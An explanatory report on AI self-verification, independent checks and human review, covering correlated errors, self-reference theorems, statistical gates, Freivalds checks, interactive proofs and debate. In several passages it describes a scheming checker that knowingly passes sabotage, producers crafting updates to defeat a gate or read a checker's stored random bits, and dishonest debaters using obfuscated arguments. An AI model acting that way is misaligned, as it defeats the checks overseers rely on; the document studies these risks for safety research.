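# Can AI systems check their own work? Self-verification, independent checks and human review

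## What self-verification is and what makes a check independent

In self-verification, an AI model judges whether its own work is right, either in the same session or in a fresh one. It may reread its answer, review code it has just written, or write tests and run the code against them. Companies also have one model check another's work. AI checks are appealing because they are fast, and AI systems now produce code and text faster than people can read it. But the checker may go wrong in the same places as the model that did the work, in which case the work passes the check and the mistake goes unnoticed. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that the MIT researcher Christian Catalini and his co-authors call AI checking of AI a "tempting shortcut" for this reason.

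*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) gives the example of a function that formats a length of time. For exactly one hour, the correct output is "1h". A model writes the function from a short request, and a model then writes tests from the same request. One of the tests has "1h 0m 0s" as its expected value. If the function prints "1h", it fails the test, and the repair step rewrites it until it prints "1h 0m 0s". If the function already prints "1h 0m 0s" because of the same misreading, it passes on the first run. In both cases, the code and the test agree on the wrong output.

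*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much this weakens a check. The researchers had five models write programs for standard benchmark tasks, kept the programs that gave wrong outputs, and asked the models for tests. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation, after the faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone, they detected 25%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. The description helped little when a model could also see the code. Models given both did only 1.9 percentage points better, on average, than models given the code alone.

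The *producer* is the system whose output is being checked. The *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects that output: a model, a program or a person. The *specification* states what counts as a correct output. For the duration function, it would need a rule about zero minutes and seconds. An *oracle* is a source of verdicts that people treat as settling whether an output is right. Oracles can be wrong, as the expected value "1h 0m 0s" was. A *label* is a verdict on a particular case that comes from outside the systems under test and is taken as true. Konstantinou and colleagues took their labels from the benchmarks' reference programs, while Haeri and Ghelichi wrote a separate test suite by hand and did not show it to any model. Studies of checking need labels because agreement between producer and checker doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong.

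### From the same session to a human reader

Checks differ in how much the checker shares with the producer. It shares the most when a model reviews its answer in the same session, because it has the same weights (the numbers set by training) and the whole conversation that led to the answer. A fresh session with the same model removes the conversation. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls this context independence, meaning that the reviewer's findings depend on the finished work and not on the transcript behind it. The reviewer still has the same weights and everything the model learned in training.

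Using another model changes the weights too, but Song notes that this guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors. Whichever model is used, a review can also lose independence if the reviewer retains memory of its earlier rounds on the same work or has a subordinate role that encourages it to defer.

A program, such as a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker, is more distant from the producer. It need not involve a trained model, but a test suite that the producer wrote will repeat any misreading the producer made of the task. A person is the most distant checker, at least in origin. But Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently of it.

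Engineers had a definition of independence long before language models. NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement in the agency's software handbook, asks for it in three respects: the reviewers took no part in development, they answer to a separate chain of command, and the developers do not control their budget. Ghanem's objection is that two organisations can satisfy all of this and still license the same model. Changing vendors does not fully solve the problem either, because different companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem lists six things that producer and checker may share:

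- training data
- model lineage, such as a common base model
- training procedure and vendor
- tools and prompts
- method of checking (a learned judgement, a fixed analysis or a proof)
- what the check is against: the model's own expectation, a written specification, or the need the system exists to meet

On this view, independence is a property of a producer and checker as a pair. A checker may be independent of one producer and closely tied to another, and the only way to find out is to measure each pair's independence.

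### How often two checkers are wrong together

Two parties make *independent errors* when knowing that one is wrong on a case does not help predict whether the other is wrong too. *Error correlation* (r) measures how much their errors fall on the same cases, and it rises from 0 for independent errors towards 1 for identical ones. A *shared error* is a case where both give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers does not reveal the mistake.

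Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out the rate of shared errors for the simplest setting, in which two models give yes-or-no verdicts on the same claims. Consider only the claims that are false. Let p1 be the probability that one model accepts such a claim and p2 the probability that the other does. Then:

shared error rate = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

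If the two parties' errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability p1·p2. The actual probability is p1·p2 plus the covariance of their errors, which equals the correlation between the errors multiplied by both standard deviations. An error that occurs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). With yes-or-no verdicts, two parties that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer.

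Suppose one checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs and another accepts 5%. The square root comes to about 0.065, and the results are these:

| Error correlation r | Wrong outputs that both accept | Share of the better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| about 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The shared error rate cannot exceed 5%, because the more accurate checker is wrong only 5% of the time. It reaches this maximum at r ≈ 0.69 rather than 1, since checkers with different error rates cannot be wrong on exactly the same items. The number of undetected errors differs tenfold between the top and bottom rows, although each checker is equally accurate in both.

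A low correlation is not enough by itself. If a team swaps the 5% checker for a less similar one that accepts 20% of wrong outputs, and r falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the shared error rate still rises from about 2.5% to 3.2%. Gorbett and colleagues warn of this trade-off.

Ghanem gives a version for a producer and its checker, in which the rate of undetected flaws equals the producer's average flaw rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus a covariance term that grows when the two tend to fail on the same cases. One can estimate the effect by dividing the checker's miss rate on the producer's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means independence. A checker that missed 5% of planted errors but 25% of the producer's would have a ratio of 5, and its score on planted errors would greatly overstate how well it catches the producer's errors.

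### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People mean different things when they say that self-verification has a ceiling. The strongest version is a *structural ceiling*, a limit that comes from how a check is set up, so better models or more checkers would not remove it. Whether a structural ceiling exists depends on which of three claims is meant.

One claim is that self-verification is logically impossible. A *sound* checker never accepts a wrong output, though it may reject right ones. A *complete* checker never rejects a right output. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider checkers that decide whether a proposed change to a program is an improvement. They prove that no such checker can always finish and be both sound and complete for every possible change. Their proof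 constructs a program that runs the checker on itself, then works if the checker rejects it and fails if the checker accepts it. The theorem covers all programs, with no limit on running time. Soundness and completeness can both be guaranteed when the checker has to judge only a bounded run, but only for the score on that run.

Statistically, adding checkers eventually stops helping much if their errors are correlated. If every pair in a panel of k equally accurate judges has error correlation r, averaging their verdicts is equivalent to averaging those of k/(1+(k−1)r) independent judges, a number called the panel's *effective votes*. At r = 0.3, nine judges have about 2.6 effective votes, and no panel, however large, exceeds about 3.3. Gorbett and colleagues cite a measurement of about two effective votes for nine leading models. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) derives a related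 bound for repeated self-critique. If every critique depends only on the output and one common set of blind spots, a hundred critiques carry no more information about correctness than the blind spots themselves do. Adding a checker that fails on different cases raises this limit.

A checker can compare an output with a specification, but nothing inside the system can establish that the specification is what people meant. NASA's handbook uses "verification" for checking that a product meets its requirements and "validation" for checking that it serves its intended purpose. In the duration example, if the specification omitted the rule about zeros, even a perfect checker would accept "1h 0m 0s". Some of what people mean is not written anywhere a model could have read it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) gives the example of code that is wrong only because it violates a company's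 unpublished internal policy.

### Shared ignorance and shared aims

A producer and a checker can miss the same error because neither has the relevant knowledge. Zietsman planted a bug in a function that computes aircraft fuel reserves, swapping the 30 minutes required for jets with the 45 required for piston aircraft. Anthropic's Claude reviewed the function five times without a specification, and each time it gave the swapped figures as the official rule. An OpenAI model also missed the bug in all five of its reviews, while Google's Gemini caught it every time. A test written from the actual rule also caught it. Better information, or a checker that has learned the rule, can fix this kind of ignorance.

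A checker may also recognise an error and deliberately let it pass. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from honest mistakes. The paper calls an AI agent "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such an agent could sabotage the research it is given. If the checker shares that objective, giving it the specification or making it more capable would not solve the problem. Planted errors would also be a poor test, because the checker could reliably flag ordinary bugs and still pass the sabotage.

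Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that undetected mistakes are dangerous even without sabotage. They also describe a problem between sabotage and ordinary mistakes. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent intends this.

### Four positions on removing the human check

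Some authors hold that self-checking is limited in principle. Moser and colleagues write that the core obstruction "is not statistical; it is structural." *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* also describes a structural property, though its bounds are conditional on shared blind spots. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that confidence estimates, repeated sampling and model judges all measure "internal model states" and not correspondence with truth. An error that training has instilled consistently will appear in every sample. Zietsman argues that a reviewer without a specification checks code against itself, and that a reviewer from another model family makes the errors less correlated but still supplies no ground truth.

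Others think people can build independence into a check. *Engineered independence* means deliberately making the checker differ from the producer in model, method, training or information, with the aim that they fail on different cases. Ghanem argues that different models, fixed analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independence for the classes of fault they cover, and sees no reason to assume that a person must supply it, since people also share biases. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* partly supports this view, since it recommends a fresh session of the same model as an easy way to make the checker's errors less correlated with the producer's.

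A third group would avoid the question by using a sound checker, for which the producer's habits don't matter. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, looks forward to AI systems that write code together with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets its specification. If the model "hallucinates" an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People could then stop reading the code, and the hard part would be getting the specification right. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026), a developer of the proof assistant Lean, wants a trusted core of a few thousand lines with the AI entirely outside it. De Moura still asks for separate reimplementations of that core and for a verifier that no AI vendor controls, and does not expect proofs to settle who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system.

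The last position is that human review may be a weaker check than its reputation suggests. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, calls human review "conceptually incoherent" for many tasks that agencies propose to give general-purpose AI. The AI does the analysis itself, so agencies get the promised savings only to the extent that people relax their oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats the criticism that oversight policies can legitimise flawed systems and let agencies shirk accountability. Ghanem would keep people for reasons other than their accuracy at finding errors: they have authority over the specification, can halt the system as a last resort, and bear accountability that current governance rules do not let them delegate.

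## What self-reference rules out, and what it leaves open

The view that self-checking is limited in principle draws on theorems that Kurt Gödel, Henry Gordon Rice and Martin Löb proved between 1931 and 1955. Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and Rice's is about computer programs.

### Formal systems that vouch for themselves

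A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent, within the system, to "this system does not prove G". Gödel had already shown that a consistent system cannot prove G, and his argument is elementary enough to carry out inside the system. So the system proves that, if it is consistent, it does not prove G. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that it does not prove G. That statement is equivalent to G, so the system would prove G and therefore be inconsistent.

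A system's proof of its own consistency would not be worth much. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. The theorem's more important consequence is that a weaker system cannot prove a stronger one consistent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the theorem concerns only what a system can derive from its own axioms, and mathematicians can show many systems to be consistent by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove.

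Löb's theorem is about whether a system can certify its own proofs in advance. Ideally, a system would prove "if I can prove A, then A is true" for every statement A. Löb showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent system proves that conditional only when it already proves A. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) concludes that a system cannot verify itself without restriction. An AI program would face the same difficulty if it had to prove the soundness of a successor that reasons from the same axioms before handing over to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact proof with approximate trust in the successor over a limited period, and argues on that basis that these limits constrain self-improvement but do not rule it out.

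In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) disputes the usual reading of Gödel. Peano arithmetic cannot prove the sentence "no number x encodes a proof of a contradiction". Artemov objects that x can also be a "non-standard" number, an infinite object that the axioms fail to exclude and that encodes no real proof. Artemov replaces the sentence with a series of statements: 0 does not encode a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, and so on. A procedure computes a proof of each statement, and Peano arithmetic proves that the procedure never fails. Artemov believes this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

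The dispute is over whether Artemov's construction counts as a proof of consistency, not over Gödel's mathematics. Peano arithmetic cannot infer "every statement in the series is true" from "every statement in the series has a proof", because that step would yield Gödel's unprovable sentence. One objection is that an inconsistent system would prove the same thing. Artemov replies that the argument is first of all an ordinary mathematical proof, and that formalising it only confirms that it uses no outside axioms. The result is a useful finite certificate that people can check by hand or with an independent proof checker, but the assurance then comes partly from outside the system.

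### A program that does the opposite of what the checker expects

Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. One such property is printing 1. Given any program M, one can write another that runs M, discards its output and then prints 1. The new program prints 1 only if M finishes. An algorithm that could always recognise programs that print 1 could therefore tell which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies the theorem to AI safety and notes that it covers only behaviour. An algorithm can easily check a property of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. The theorem also does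 not rule out proofs about how one particular program behaves.

Moser and colleagues call the checker in their theorem a "gate". They acknowledge that the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's, but their proof also shows how to build a candidate that defeats any given gate. In full, it runs as follows:

1. A program scores 1 if, on input 0, it finishes and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current program p outputs 0, so a candidate q is an improvement exactly when it scores 1.
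2. Suppose some gate always finishes and is both sound and complete, so that it accepts all improvements and nothing else.
3. Write q so that it runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate is not complete.

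The argument requires q to be able to refer to its own code, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. The proof has also been formalised in Lean.

Moser and colleagues show that no gate can always find even one improvement, let alone judge every candidate correctly, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. They build a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it does not. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the gate picks the first proposal, it picks a failure, and if it picks anything else or nothing, it misses the only improvement.

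Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips and choose the more probable verdict. That program would always be right, which makes it a gate of the kind already ruled out. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists.

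### Time limits, and what they miss

The impossibility disappears if running time and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose a program must output 1 within T steps to score 1, and the gate considers at most B proposals, each generated within a fixed time limit. The gate can run every proposal for T steps and return the first that beats the current program. It always finishes, never returns a non-improvement, and finds an improvement if the B proposals include one. The self-referential candidate no longer works because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

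This guarantee holds only for the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score, which has no time limit, falls. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
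| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another that the program used to solve slowly. A gate that measured the time-limited score perfectly would accept all three updates. Nobody is trying to fool the gate, and no program refers to itself. The authors suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the producer adapted to the schedule of longer evaluations.

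### Statistical gates over many rounds

A model that reviews updates is a statistical gate, since it will accept some harmful changes and reject some safe ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what happens when such a gate has to decide again and again. Let δₙ be the probability that it accepts a harmful change in round n, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the δₙ to add up to a finite total, so that risk stays bounded, and the TPRₙ to add up to infinity, so that improvement never stops. For a classifier, however, the two are linked:

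TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

C reflects how different safe and harmful changes look to the classifier. Suppose the permitted risk shrinks as c/n^p, with p above 1. The acceptance rates for safe changes then add up to at most a constant times the sum of 1/n^(pβ). Choosing β so that pβ exceeds 1, as in the proof, makes this sum finite. The expected number of improvements the gate accepts is therefore finite, however long it runs.

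Scrivens also calculates an upper limit on the sum of the acceptance rates for safe changes over N rounds, given a total risk B. If the classifier's features follow normal distributions whose means are Δ standard deviations apart, the limit is N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a million rounds, B = 1 and Δ = 1, the limit is about 87, while a sound gate that accepted half of all safe changes would reach 500,000.

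These results need several assumptions:

- Safe and harmful changes overlap in the features that the classifier sees.
- The changes are to continuous parameters, and the basic theorem also assumes that their distribution stays the same from round to round.
- The permitted risk shrinks at least as fast as the power law above. If it shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), a classifier can in principle satisfy both demands, although the finite limit still applies.

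The sound gate in the comparison starts from parameters already verified as safe by a margin m. If the system's behaviour changes by at most L for each unit of change in the parameters, then all parameters within a distance of m/L are also safe, and the gate only has to measure the distance. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by changing 147,456 add-on parameters. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the region were safe, but 92 of 100 outside it were also safe, so the gate would reject many safe changes. At this scale, L was an estimate with a safety factor, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being high enough.

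The difference between statistics and proof explains less of the contrast between 87 and 500,000 than it first appears to. The distance gate is also a yes-or-no rule, but it escapes the limit because its region contains no harmful changes that could overlap with safe ones. It has access to all the parameters and a verified starting point, while the classifier gets a few summary features. The region is small, however. By Scrivens's formal bounds, a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B would leave it after about two fine-tuning steps, and further improvement would require verifying a new starting point.

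Scrivens argues that a panel of classifiers that must all agree is itself a classifier, so the limit applies to it too. This is right if the classifiers all use the same features. If they have different information, Δ may be larger for the panel than for any member, and the limit rises quickly with Δ. By the same formula, doubling Δ from 1 to 2 raises the limit from 87 to about 2,950.

### How far the impossibility reaches

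Moser and colleagues' theorem rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. The undetected errors that make self-verification risky are failures of soundness, and a gate can avoid all of them if it rejects some good work. It can do this without rejecting everything by requiring each update to come with a valid proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself, works this way. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements, because a program could in principle list every update the gate would accept, but no program can list every real improvement. For most purposes this is tolerable, since a rejected update can be revised and some sound checks take little computation.

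The defeating candidate must also be able to respond to the gate's decision. A producer could make this possible by querying the gate, learning from earlier acceptances and rejections, or reading the reviewer's comments. Moser and colleagues grant that their construction fails if the producer has no such access, but they consider denying that access a strong restriction. A coding agent that revises its work until the tests pass has this access. Even without it, Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. But we can't tell from either theorem how often a reviewer will miss an ordinary mistake. The "1h 0m 0s" error in the earlier example involves no self-reference, and the function finishes almost immediately.

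The theorem covers every computable checker, including a separate machine that checks another's work. Moser and colleagues show that a group of interacting agents is equivalent to a single program, so the theorem still applies when the reviewer comes from another company. Because it limits self-verification and independent checking equally, it gives no reason to prefer an independent checker. If self-verification is worse, that must be because the producer and checker share errors or aims.

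Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that handing the check to a more capable AI leads to an endless regress, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must also be general, and so just as hard to verify. This assumes that the supervisor has to work out on its own whether the system is safe. If the system must supply a proof, a small, simple program can check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that limiting AI systems to finite, halting configurations lets us check any one configuration, but not certify all of them at once. A gate that checks each new version before release doesn't need to certify every configuration, although checking even one may take impractically long.

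### Whether a human reviewer escapes

Moser and colleagues write that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure that always finishes. But if a computer could, even in principle, reproduce the person's judgement, and the person always answered by a deadline, the person would also be a computable gate, and some candidate would defeat it. In practice, nobody could write that candidate without a simulation of the person.

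The philosopher J.R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human minds exceed any machine. They say that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a sentence that people can see is true but the machine cannot prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that this argument fails. The sentence is true only if the machine is consistent, and people cannot always tell whether it is. In 1967, Paul Benacerraf concluded more cautiously that a person may well be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one.

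*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) makes a related argument: if people assume the AI system is accurate, they can conclude that some outputs are correct even though the system itself has to abstain. This is little help to a reviewer, whose job is to find out whether the system is accurate. The case for human review therefore has to rest on how well people detect errors and on their authority over the specification, not on these theorems.

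### Choices for people who build gates

Designers of automatic gates have to choose what to give up. They can accept some false rejections, limit running time and the number of proposals, or restrict updates to a language simple enough that a program can decide how each update affects the score. Moser and colleagues also mention giving the gate more computing power than the producer, but they say that which restriction restores which guarantee is an open problem.

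Designers also control how much the producer learns about the gate. Hiding the reviewer's comments and scores makes it harder to tailor an update to the gate, although the producer can still learn from which updates pass. None of these measures requires a person to read every update, but someone still has to choose the score. In the six-task example, the harm came entirely from a score that didn't count slow but correct answers.

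## Checks that do not depend on who produced the answer

The theorems about self-reference rule out a perfect judge of all programs, but many tasks are much narrower. For some of them, a simple checker can catch almost every wrong answer from a far more powerful producer, even one trying to deceive it. This holds whether or not the checker and producer make independent errors.

### Checking a matrix product

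The standard example is a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a producer multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, and returns the result C. A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the producer returns (4, 4) and (10, 9).

The checker doesn't redo the multiplication. It flips a coin for each column of C to get a vector r of zeros and ones. It then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. For the wrong C, the four possible vectors give these results:

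| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | caught |

A wrong product of any size passes this check with probability at most 1/2, as the University of Washington's *Lecture 13* proves. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Suppose every coin has been flipped except the one for column j. Entry i of (AB − C)r will then be a fixed number if the last coin gives 0, and that number plus d if it gives 1. At most one of these can be zero, so the check catches the error with probability at least 1/2. According to lecture slides from UIUC (2019), k independent trials all miss the error with probability at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million for 20 trials.

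Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications of single numbers, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

The guarantee depends on the producer being unable to predict the coin flips when it chose C. If the checker always used (1, 1), it would only compare row totals, and a producer that returned the rows (4, 4) and (9, 9) would pass every time. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggest that checkers in real-time systems generate random bits in advance and store them. This protects reasonably well against ordinary bugs, but an AI producer that could read the stored bits could defeat the check.

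An AI reviewer with a low average miss rate may still miss the errors that the producer tends to make. Freivalds' check does not have this weakness, because its chance of accepting a wrong product is at most one in a million for any wrong product the producer might return.

### Programs that help check themselves

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced a general notion of a program checker. The checker receives a program, an input and the program's answer, and it may also run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept if the program is correct on every input and reject if the given answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

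Blum and Kannan also require the checker to be much faster than any correct program for the task, not counting the time taken by the program being checked. As Ergün, Kannan and colleagues explain in *Spot-Checkers* (1999), a limit of this kind forces the checker to be different from every program that solves the task. The checker therefore can't be a second solver with the same bug. This engineered independence is unusually strict because it follows from the running time, without any need to compare how people built the two programs.

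Sometimes a faulty program can be used to correct its own answers. Suppose a program is meant to multiply whole numbers by a constant a and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed N, but it is wrong on 1% of inputs. To get a reliable answer for x, pick a random number s from 0 to N − 1, run the program on x + s and on s, and subtract the second answer from the first. If both answers are right, the result is a(x + s) − as = ax. Each input, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number in the range, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the program always fails on x. Repeating this with new values of s and taking the most common result makes an error less likely. Methods like this treat the program as a black box, so, as *Testing Correcting* points out, the results do not depend on what the program is.

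This is self-verification, and it works because the random number changes the inputs to ones the program usually gets right. Asking a language model to review the same code five times has no such effect, as Claude's repeated reviews of the aircraft fuel function showed.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the producer (the "prover") gives an answer and the checker (the "verifier") then questions it. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* gives two requirements. An honest producer must be able to convince the checker of a right answer, and the checker must catch a lying producer with high probability, even if the producer has unlimited computing power. The second requirement, called "soundness" in this setting, allows a small chance of error, which the checker can reduce by repeating the process.

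Suppose a producer claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker can test this claim without working out for itself whether the networks match. It secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, shows the producer the result, and asks which network it came from. If the networks are different, a producer with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the producer can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

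Adi Shamir proved that any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof with a fast checker, even if solving the problem takes exponentially long. The producer may need an impractical amount of time, so later researchers looked for "doubly-efficient" proofs. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found one for computations that split well into parallel parts. The producer does a feasible amount of work, and the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

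### What breaks when people decide what is correct

These methods need an exact definition of the right answer. Freivalds' check relies on the equation A(Br) = (AB)r, and nobody has a similar equation for whether a contract clause is fair. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that a computation can question without seeing how it reaches its answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem does not hold in general once computations can consult a black box.

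A better proof system cannot fully solve this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no interactive proof with an efficient checker covers all computations of this kind. Suppose, for example, that a result depends on whether people would answer "yes" to an odd or even number of questions out of 1,000. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a checker has to verify all 1,000. Researchers have responded by either adding a second producer or restricting the computation.

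### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed versions in which the honest model does little more work than it would need to solve the problem, while the dishonest one may have unlimited computing power. The simplest works like this:

1. Model A writes out every step of its work, including its predictions of what people would say wherever the work calls for human judgement.
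2. Model B names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The checker looks only at that step and the earlier material it depends on, and asks a person if the step involves a judgement.
4. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the work. B has no wrong step to name if A's work is correct. A person answers at most one question, however long the work is. In another version, A describes the state of the work at the halfway point, B chooses the half that contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left. This takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

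Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for questions on which people disagree. Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Model A excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, the question goes to human raters, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The number of judgements needed does not grow with the length of the work, but it does grow with K², where K measures how strongly the final result can respond to small changes in how people answer. Even with K = 1, the constants in the paper's protocol mean that settling one disputed step would take about 20 million judgements, because the checker has to detect a difference of 1/600 between A's prediction and the raters' answers.

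Debate also depends on the models. Chen and colleagues object that the debating models must have equal abilities and that one of them must be truthful. Training is supposed to produce a truthful debater by rewarding each model for winning, which works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute. But a dishonest model may be able to construct an argument whose flaw would take the honest one exponentially long to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

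Shared errors are a problem for debate too. If both models had learned the swapped fuel figures, B would not flag the error in A's work, and nobody would ask a person to judge it. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the honest model can predict human judgement accurately. This assumption matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run debates without human feedback and trust A's output unless B points out a flaw.

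### One untrusted model

Chen and colleagues use only the first model and do not assume that it is honest. They require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In the version with the fewest steps, the model lists every oracle question and answer used in the computation, and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that it cannot change the list later. The model then proves that the listed answers lead to the claimed result, and the checker compares a random sample of them with the real oracle's answers.

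Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgements and its result stays correct if up to 5% of them are wrong. If the claimed result is false, more than 5% of the listed answers must be false, so random checks will probably find one. The chance that 270 random checks all miss the false answers is less than one in a million, and it would be no higher with 10 million judgements.

Robustness is a demanding condition, however. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one of 1,000 clauses is bad, changing a single judgement turns the verdict from "bad" to "good". That makes ε less than 1/1,000, so the protocol would need more than 2,000 (2/ε) spot checks, and reading every clause would be quicker. Asking several people and taking the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues suggest, doesn't help here. With five people per clause, three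 changed answers out of 5,000 would be enough to hide the bad clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention real cases in which misplaced commas cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Debate works better when there is a single bad clause, since an honest opponent only has to point to it.

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that are not robust, in which the checker queries an oracle just once. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, so that a false list of answers would disagree with it at almost every point. A database can be converted into this form, but no such form is known for human judgement.

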